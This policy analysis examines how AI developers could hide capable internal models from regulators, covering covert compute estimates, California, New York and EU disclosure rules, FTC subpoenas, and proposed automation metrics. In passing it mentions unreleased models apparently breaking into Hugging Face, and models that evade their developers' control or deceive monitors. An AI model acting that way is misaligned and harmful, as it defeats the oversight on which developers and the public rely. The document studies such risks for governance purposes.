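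A cooling tower on a small building is a fairly strong sign of a secret data centre, but it isn't enough on its own. If every such data centre had a tower, seeing one would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. But among five million small buildings, 150,000 would have towers, and hardly any of those would be secret data centres. Analysts therefore have to add other evidence, such as the type of tower, electricity use and building permits. Smaller sites are even harder to detect, since 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

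Deliberate concealment makes all this much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also derive a rough ceiling from sales. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and they expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. That ceiling isn't very reassuring, because a hidden cluster of that size would be nearly as large as Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

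The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) before an agreement with the United States to slow AI development. China could do this without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year ahead and that both governments act competently. In the project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so China's share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

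The estimate comes from a model of covert projects, and the project that built it says its own team had differing intuitions about it. The model also counts a covert project as detected only when American officials have unambiguous evidence, which they might lack even if they have several weak signs.

Nuclear inspections work much better when inspectors know where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from sites that governments have declared. The agency has no comparable process for finding undeclared sites. Its record of finding them is "spotty", and it relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In the early 1990s, for example, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons using secret facilities.

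AI research may be harder to find than a weapons programme. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a project to build a leading model will eventually need far more chips. Automation removes another clue, because copies of an AI system are harder to spot than a group of experts who have stopped publishing or moved to a remote town.

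Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty he helped write, also provides for whistleblowers because states may struggle to detect such projects even with all their intelligence gathering. Neither work gives a probability of success.

These estimates mostly concern governments or groups that have to hide their chips. A leading developer can run a secret model in a data centre that analysts already know about, so to detect it, an intelligence agency would need a source inside the company or access to its messages.

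## What must developers disclose about internal use today?

Governments can order a developer to tell them about a hidden model instead of inferring its existence from chips or gossip. California already requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union asks developers how they use their models to build other models. But none of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell the public that an unreleased model exists.

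| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers with a model trained using over 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models with some link to New York | Providers of models trained using over 10²⁵ operations |
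| What triggers the duty | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Placing a model on the EU market |
| What they report about internal use | A summary of the assessment | The same | How they use the model, including to develop other models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | On release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
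| Does the public see it? | No | No | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that Mythos Preview used roughly 10²⁷ operations, well above the compute threshold. But a company that is funded by investors and has no sales would be exempt from the reporting duty however capable its models were, and that kind of company has the least need to release them.

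Large developers must send their summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law sets no minimum content for a summary, so a company could describe its internal models as a group without naming the newest one or giving any of its test scores.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the summaries further. The risk has to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, and it has to come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Speeding up AI research isn't on the list. A company that relied on a hidden model for most of its research would have to consider whether the model might escape its control, but it wouldn't have to report how much of the research the model did.

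The duty also covers only "any assessment" of these risks, so a company that hasn't done an assessment doesn't have to summarise anything. It can't avoid assessments altogether, because it must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses the risks of internal use. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides when an assessment is due.

The framework is public, but it describes procedures and needn't mention any particular model. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for use. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore have invited experts test a hidden model without having to publish a report.

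An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments of their internal models. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than $1 million every eight minutes.

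SB 53 bans false statements only on certain subjects. A developer may not materially mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If an executive falsely claimed that the company had nothing much better than its public model, the Attorney General would have to show that the claim was about catastrophic risk, and an executive who declined to comment would face even less legal risk.

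The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If the federal government wanted a company to work in secret, which is one of the motives discussed earlier, a contract might be enough to stop the company's reports to California.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

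The amendment, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it in January, gives officials somewhat more power than California officials have. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office can share summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General. California's law explicitly permits sharing incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention these summaries.

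Large developers must also register with the New York office every two years, or sooner if the details change. The registration covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. False information can cost the company $1,000 a day.

The most important difference may be that the New York office can make rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. So it could try to require developers to list their internal models, or to report how much research those models do, without a new law. But the Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could avoid the Act by keeping a hidden model away from staff and servers in the state.

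### Reports after an accident

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and to state whether internal use was involved. A report could bring a hidden model to officials' attention, but the threshold for reporting is high.

The Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified as a reportable incident. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have qualified only if the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer therefore may not have to report to either state when its unreleased model breaks into another company.

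### What the EU asks about research use

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and so belongs in this group, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train passes the threshold after 1% of its training, so the Commission could learn about the model months before release.

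Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) comes closer than either American law to requiring disclosure of AI research automation. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model they place on the market. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

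Under Measure 7.3, the company should report what techniques and assets, including other AI models, it will use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. An honest report could reveal a stronger model already in use. For example, if Anthropic planned to improve Mythos 5 using Model 2, its report on Mythos 5 should at least hint at Model 2.

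The AI Office gets these reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But the Code calls for descriptions rather than measurements. A company might satisfy Measure 7.1 by writing that its researchers use the model "heavily", which is as much as Anthropic told the public about Mythos 5 and Model 2. Measure 7.3 calls only for a "high-level description".

The Commission can now enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

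### Does the EU Act cover a model that only its developer uses?

The Model Report is due when a developer places a model on the European market. The law is unsettled on whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. Pistillo (2026), who also co-wrote the Apollo study of internal deployment, sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and concludes that the Act could cover most such models.

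His case starts from the difference between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools people need to use it. The Act applies to companies "putting into service" AI systems, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". This seems to cover a company that lets its staff in Dublin use an internal coding agent. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system in their work, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. An American developer might therefore come under the Act by sending a hidden model's research results to a European office.

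For general-purpose models, as opposed to systems, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. Pistillo argues that this can include models used internally, citing Recital 97, which treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article.) A model isn't much use for research until somebody connects it to code, data and computing power, so nearly every internal research model would qualify on this reading.

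He also considers a bolder argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes use in the company's own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase that way. But he doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

A developer could cite several exceptions to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes into service. Pistillo argues, however, that Article 2(8) covers only building a system and stops applying once staff start to use it.

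Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo argues that the exemption usually wouldn't cover a model that does only AI research, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. To separate the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research includes improving a production process. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that people can study it would be scientific research, while getting more work out of the chips that train the next commercial model would be product research.

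He concedes the analogy is loose. CERN's particle collider is enormous and purely scientific, while a general discovery about training may end up in a product years later.

The best argument against coverage is also in Recital 97, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The recital exempts a provider that uses its own model for "purely internal processes" if these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The test is the same in the Commission's FAQ, where a model counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

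Whether the Act covers a hidden model may depend on what "essential" means. A developer could argue that its next product would have arrived without the model, only later. This is plausible if the model saved programmers some time, but much less so if it designed most of the product's training. The Act is more likely to cover a hidden model that does more of the research, but officials would have to know how much it does to prove that the Act applies.

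The FAQ isn't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. If the court took the broad view, developers' obligations would go beyond confidential reports. Providers of general-purpose models on the market must also publish a summary of their training content, so a developer would, in principle, have to publish one even for a model it was trying to hide.

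### How serious are the gaps?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the laws of California, New York and the EU, and a proposed US federal law. It found that all four had unclear scope, relied on occasional assessments of systems that keep changing, and left regulators dependent on what companies tell them. The legal texts support most of these findings, with some qualifications.

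The duty to send summaries covers internal use of any amount, so a developer couldn't escape it by arguing that only a few people used the model. Kwon and Casper object that neither American state defines "extensive" internal use, but this matters less than they suggest because the word "extensively" appears only in the list of what a company's framework must describe. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk and the revenue threshold are bigger gaps.

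Two of their claims about the EU are also in tension. They accept Pistillo's argument that most internal models would count as placed on the market. Yet they expect European regulators to get only a company's general safety framework for such models, because Model Reports are due only for models on the market. If Pistillo is right, developers would owe Model Reports for most internal models too.

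Their second objection, about timing, is stronger. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with new training and new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report. A period of secret use as long as Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview could fit between two of California's quarterly summaries.

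The EU's Code deals with this better on paper. Signatories must update a Model Report if the model's abilities or uses change enough to undermine their case that its risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of relevant changes include access to more tools and more computing for inference. But the company judges whether a change is big enough to require an update, and a series of small changes might never seem big enough.

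Kwon and Casper point out that both states ask for summaries rather than the underlying data, and that neither has a way to verify them. They add that regulators may have no power to demand information about a system until they show that the law covers it, which they can't do without that information.

This is a serious difficulty with an unknown company, but less so with the few leading developers, which are well known. An official with the power to demand answers could ask OpenAI to list every model its staff had used since January, without knowing beforehand which models the list would include. California lacks that power, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to demand documents or inspect anything.

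### The federal position

A short-lived federal rule came closer to revealing a hidden model's existence. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. Because training triggered the duty, a company couldn't avoid it by never releasing the model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had also proposed a more detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never took effect.

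The federal government has since tried to stop states from filling the gap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law overrides it. Congress might also adopt SB 53 as the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against this.

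A tougher proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could break the law for years with an internal model and face no consequences unless someone reported it or the company released the model. If Congress doesn't pass a bill by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

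For now, investigators can demand more information than federal reporting rules require. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

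Within the rules, a company chooses what to write in a routine report, but a subpoena can force it to hand over existing documents, such as emails, test results, early drafts and records of which projects got the most chips. Investigators can then question executives about them under oath. If the FTC asked for everything on the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, OpenAI would presumably have to produce its records on the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. Investigators could also ask for the unredacted versions of a company's published safety documents. California requires companies to keep those versions for five years.

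But the FTC can look for secret models only as part of an investigation within its powers, such as whether a company misled its customers. The company can challenge demands that go too far, and the process can take months. The FTC generally keeps the documents it obtains confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may learn only that an investigation exists.

### Has anyone checked the reports?

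A developer that followed California's default schedule should have sent three summaries by the beginning of December 2026. The public can't tell whether any company did, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need it.

The law requires the Office to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries of internal use. From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report, which will cover only incidents and leave out the companies' names. The Attorney General must publish a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Neither the Office nor the Attorney General has to reveal how many developers sent summaries or whether the summaries were accurate.

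Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in November 2025 that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports that prediction. There is no public evidence that officials have compared a summary with a company's internal records. The closest thing to such a check was METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Anthropic joined voluntarily.

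### Could a developer comply and still hide its best model?

The rules differ in which parts of the secret they would reveal to officials.

| Rule | Existence | Capability | Extent of research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the summary identifies the model | Only where it bears on catastrophic risk | No |
| New York | The same, unless the office asks for more | The same | Not unless the office asks |
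| EU, for a model sold in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| EU, for a model used only inside the company | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| FTC subpoena | If relevant to the investigation | If relevant | If relevant |

Only the EU has a standing rule that requires developers to report on all three, but it clearly applies only to models that the developer sells there. For those models, the main thing a developer can still hide is how much research they do, because the Code lets it describe that in a few words.

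A developer could probably obey all the current rules and still keep its best model unknown to the public. Suppose it finished the model in January, used it for a year at its California headquarters, and kept the model and its output out of New York and Europe. It would publish its safety framework, which needn't mention the model. Every three months, it would assess the risk of its internal models and send the state a summary. If it were listed on the stock market, it would also have to avoid misleading its investors, and an accident or a subpoena could reveal the model. Otherwise the public wouldn't learn about the model, and California's officials might read all four summaries without realising that the company had a new one.

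## Would the proposed reporting rules expose a developer that hides?

Officials learn that a new model exists when its developer launches it as a product. Internal use gives them no such signal, as Kwon and Casper point out, and current laws let a developer describe that use in a few vague words. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed more detailed reports, with support from some people at the developers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to consider requiring standardised reports on AI research automation. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

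### What developers would report

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions about the capability, usage, safeguards and governance of internal models. A developer would publish general answers and give sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. It would do this in a separate, regular report, because reports tied to product launches can leave out research unrelated to the product.

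The proposal also includes a shortlist of four questions for companies that find 15 too many. These cover how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, what worrying behaviour the company looks for, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The shortlist would help reveal that a hidden model exists and how capable it is. But it omits the questions about which tasks the models do, how long they work unsupervised and how much computing they use, so it would reveal little about how much the company uses them.

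Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use, considering whether it could do serious harm, would be inclined to, and would get the chance. The developer would consider the same three questions for employees who might misuse the model. If a change seriously undermined the previous argument, the developer would have 14 days to send a new one.

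Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", under which a company would write two documents before deploying a model internally. One is a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, and the other is a policy on who may use the model and for what. Staff with access would get both documents, and so would a government agency, at least once internal models became a matter of national security. The proposal cites chemical regulation as one precedent. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity and how many people will be exposed to it.

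The other two proposals focus on measurements more than documents. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define 14 metrics of AI research automation and its effects. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe produced a similar list of signs to look for inside companies, including how they divide their research spending and the size of the tasks they delegate to AI.

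Anthropic's six weeks of secret work with Mythos Preview, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, show how much the timing rules differ.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | When officials would have heard of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | A decision to deploy a model internally | By 24 February |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | A substantially more capable or riskier internal model | By 10 March |
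| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in internal use, or 90 days since the last report | Soon after 24 February if Anthropic judged the change significant, otherwise as late as 25 May |
| Chan, Padarath and colleagues | No fixed trigger | Perhaps never, since most of the metrics describe the company's research as a whole |
| Toner and colleagues | No fixed trigger | Only if officials asked about the internal-public gap |

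All the triggers depend on the developer's judgement. Maheshwari and colleagues leave less room for argument by including any model riskier than everything the developer has released, but the developer still decides whether a model is riskier.

### Capital's share of research spending

The easiest metric to calculate is probably the capital share:

capital share = research computing costs ÷ all research spending × 100

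If AI takes over work from people, a company should spend more on computing relative to salaries, and its capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to computing, should rise. For example, if a company's research spending of 100 shifts from 60 on staff and 40 on computing to 30 on staff and 70 on computing, its capital share rises from 40% to 70%. Two very different changes could produce that rise.

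| | Before | AI replaces staff | Experiments get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing for training and experiments | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| Computing for AI agents that do research | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Capital share | 40% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle column, the company has replaced half its staff with AI agents. In the last column, it has cut staff to pay for bigger experiments, which people still design and run. It could also have reached the same split, 30% staff and 70% computing, without cutting anyone, by keeping staff spending at 60 and raising computing spending from 40 to 140.

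Prices can also affect the capital share. If chips became 30% more expensive, capital spending would rise from the original 40 to 52 and its share would rise to 46%, even though the company was doing the same research.

Maheshwari and colleagues suggest a better measure, the ratio of spending on inference for AI research to spending on researchers' salaries. In the example, this ratio starts at 5/60, or 0.08, and rises to 1.17 if AI replaces staff but only to 0.17 if the experiments get larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly want companies to report separately what they spend on people, on computing for experiments and on running AI systems that do research.

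A developer could still exploit the overlap between the last two. For example, an AI agent might generate practice problems for another model and test that model on them. This is partly research labour and partly an experiment, so the developer has to choose how to record it. If it classed 20 of the 35 units in the middle column as experiments, the ratio would fall from 1.17 to 0.5 without a plainly false entry in the accounts.

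### The share of inference that goes to internal models

Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a company's internal inference goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. A rising share could mean that staff or their agents are relying more on models the public can't use.

But their definition of an internally deployed model includes released models that do privileged tasks. A company that used only its public model for research could therefore report a share close to 100%, and the figure wouldn't change if it then switched to a hidden model. To expose a hidden model, the question would have to be about unreleased models.

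The choice of unit also affects how large a hidden model's share of inference appears. Charnock and colleagues would let companies measure inference in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Suppose a hidden model produces 10% of the tokens but needs ten times as much computing per token as the public model. It then uses 53% of the computing, and the company could truthfully report either 10% or 53%.

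A share also does not show growth in total inference. If a hidden model took half of all internal inference in both January and June, the reported figure would be the same even if the total had grown tenfold. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would compare internal inference with inference for customers, which helps distinguish automation from company growth. A report every 90 days that averages only the final month would also leave out the first two months, when the hidden model might have been used most.

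### How researchers spend their time

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work. A shift from doing the research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation.

Reporting how researchers spend their time would work much better for a company that uses AI everywhere than for one with a small secret team. Suppose that 20 of a company's 500 researchers use a hidden model, and that the share of their time spent directing and checking AI rises from 20% to 80%. The company-wide average rises by only 2.4 percentage points, and the median hardly moves. Separate figures for each team would show the change, but they would also reveal more about the company's priorities.

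Surveys have the same weakness, because researchers who don't know about a hidden model can't report its effects. The questions can also mislead. METR concluded that Anthropic's survey in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also criticised the report's wider argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Every researcher at a company might truthfully answer that no model could replace a junior colleague, even if the company was progressing twice as fast as before. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore want companies to pay attention to the exact wording, who answered, and how long people spent on each question.

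### Other measures of automation

| Metric | How to calculate it | Possible sign of acceleration | How a true figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Lines written by AI ÷ all lines added | The share rises | It can combine code from public and hidden models |
| Autonomous work | Research work that AI finishes with little supervision ÷ all research work | The share rises | Many trivial tasks can outweigh a few important ones |
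| AI-designed experiments | Computing for experiments that AI designs ÷ computing for all experiments | The share rises | The company can credit a design to the person who approved it |
| Human review | Changes to the training process that an expert reviews ÷ all such changes | The share falls | A quick glance can count as a review |
| Researcher headcount | Researchers in each team, by seniority | Fewer people produce as much | Headcount may rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
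| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given test score | The fall gets steeper | The company can choose a test on which progress has been slow |

Companies already publish some of these. Anthropic, for example, attributes over 80% of its merged code to Claude, but "Claude" could mean a model that anyone can buy or one that only Anthropic has. The figure also has little room to rise, however much the models improve.

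Anthropic's figures on autonomous work are more revealing. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A company that wanted to hide its use of AI could keep such a figure low by having a person approve each step, even if that person almost never changed anything.

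Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of these metrics are lagging indicators. They add that progress could speed up suddenly when AI takes over the last task where people were slowing it down, such as deciding what to research. The metrics would hardly change, because AI was already doing almost everything else.

The internal-public gap, meaning how a developer's best internal model compares with its best public one, may be more useful for finding a hidden model than for tracking automation in general. If officials ask about the gap, a developer with a secret model has to admit it, refuse to answer or mislead them. Toner and colleagues mark the gap as one of the easier indicators to collect but not as one of the most valuable, which seems fair for tracking automation.

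### Objections to disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A breakdown of a developer's computing would show rivals how much it has and how well it uses it, and might reveal a major training run long before the resulting model was ready. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate this breakdown as highly sensitive and the capital share as moderately sensitive. Disclosure could also intensify competition, because companies that learned a rival had moved many of its chips from customers to internal research might feel they had to do the same.

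Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell the public after a short delay. The delay would protect the company's launch plans, but it has to be short, because a secret acceleration that lasted six months would be over before a six-month delay ended.

Publishing only industry totals, an option Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention, would protect individual companies better, but it would also hide the company that outsiders most want to find. If five equally large developers each used 20% of their computing for internal agents and one of them jumped to 70%, the industry average would rise only to 30%. Only the body collecting the figures would know whether one company had changed a lot or all five had changed a little.

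Most of the proposals therefore rely on confidential reports. Stix and colleagues would give the public little more than an outline of a company's safety arrangements, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about rogue employees in a separate confidential annex, because details of who has access and how the company monitors them could help a thief. They also warn companies to consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from a report.

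Keeping the reports confidential addresses much of the worry about rivals and thieves, but it makes lies harder to catch, because an engineer who has never seen her company's report can't notice that her model is missing from it. Stix and colleagues propose sharing system cards with the staff who use a model, which would partly solve this if those staff could also see what the company had told the government.

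The work of complying seems a weaker objection. Charnock and colleagues expect most of that work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Calculating the capital share needs only figures that companies already collect for their budgets and taxes. Time-tracking is harder, because someone has to build the software and persuade researchers to accept it on their computers.

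Disclosure rules might also discourage companies from investigating their own models, since a company that has to report everything it finds may prefer not to look. Maheshwari and colleagues propose making developers explain why they left out any recommended evidence, so that officials could tell whether a test didn't make sense to run or the company avoided it. Requiring particular measurements would go further, but the requirements could become outdated, as Anthropic's most concrete tests have.

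Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could make companies less forthcoming. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally with officials, and a legal duty could give the companies' lawyers more say over what they share. That is a serious drawback if most developers are honest. It matters less for a developer that wants to hide its best model, because that developer wouldn't mention the model informally anyway.

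### What a vague question allows

Under the proposed rules, honest developers would give officials much better information than they have now. The rules might have almost as much effect on a developer that wants to keep its model secret but won't lie about it. That effect would depend on how precise the questions are.

Developers can give vague answers to broad questions. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that "AI assistance is used in practically all parts of the company". Google said it uses AI assistance in almost all its coding, technical design and work on research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Both statements could stay true while a company went from using AI as a programming aid to letting it run most of the research.

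A precise question might require a developer to list every model that used more than 1% of its research computing in the past 90 days, with the date staff first used it and its exact share. The developer could then keep its best model off the list only by lying or by using it very little. The rule would have to group versions of the same model together, because a developer could otherwise divide its use among 40 versions and keep each below the threshold. Maheshwari and colleagues note that internal models often exist as short-lived variants.

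Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate. Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share information selectively to attract investors, while Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. The same company could do both, boasting to investors about AI-written code while giving officials a low figure for autonomous research. Precise definitions would make such contradictions easier to spot.

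### What if the developer lies?

Charnock and colleagues accept that reports may be hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Companies must already publish their safety frameworks, which gives regulators a written record to use if a claim proves false. This argument is plausible for a company that expects officials to watch it for years, but less so for one that believes six months of secrecy could put it permanently ahead.

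A developer deciding whether to lie would weigh the benefit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose secrecy is worth $500 million to it. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $5 billion for lying to lose money on average. If the chance is 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too low in either case. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with annual sales at Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate, that would be about $2 billion, which is enough if the chance of getting caught is 50% but not if it is 10%.

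Doubling the chance of getting caught therefore deters a company as much as doubling the fine, and may be easier than persuading a legislature to approve fines of several billion dollars. Personal penalties would help too, because an executive who would risk a fine for the company might not risk prison. The chief executives of companies listed in the United States have to certify their financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

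A reporting duty would also strengthen legal protection for employees who report a hidden model. At present, an engineer who works with one may have nothing illegal to report. If the company had to list its models and left one out, it would be breaking the law, and California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for telling the government, even if she had never worked on safety. Contractors would still need separate protection.

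The company might also have to tell more people about the secret model, because somebody has to assemble the figures on computing, reconcile them with the accounts and approve the report. If this raised the number of insiders from 20 to 60, the invented leak rate used earlier (one insider in 200 each year) would raise the chance of a leak within a year from 9.5% to 26%. The company could avoid this by giving false data to compliance staff who didn't know about the model, but those staff might notice that the figures were inconsistent.

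The rules would have a good chance of exposing such a developer if they made it account for all its computing. A developer that reported its total capacity and its customer inference would give outsiders the two numbers they most need to estimate its residual compute. To conceal a model, it would have to report the model's work under another heading, such as experiments, and keep that entry consistent with its cloud bills, its accounts and its logs of chip activity. Independent auditors could compare these records if the law required the company to keep them and let the auditors see them. Without such checks, officials would have only unverified claims. Maheshwari and colleagues write that "reporting alone is not sufficient", and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

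Some false reports would be discovered only when the developer released the hidden model or a successor. Officials could then ask when the company had trained the model and when staff had first used it, and check whether the reports from those months mentioned it. For this to work, the law would have to allow penalties years after a false report and require the company to keep its records for that long. A developer that never released the model would not face this check, so it would have less to fear from lying.

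## What could auditors, inspectors and chip monitoring establish?

A developer's report is more credible if somebody can compare it with the company's internal records. The outsiders who have done this so far were there by invitation and saw only what the developers agreed to show them.

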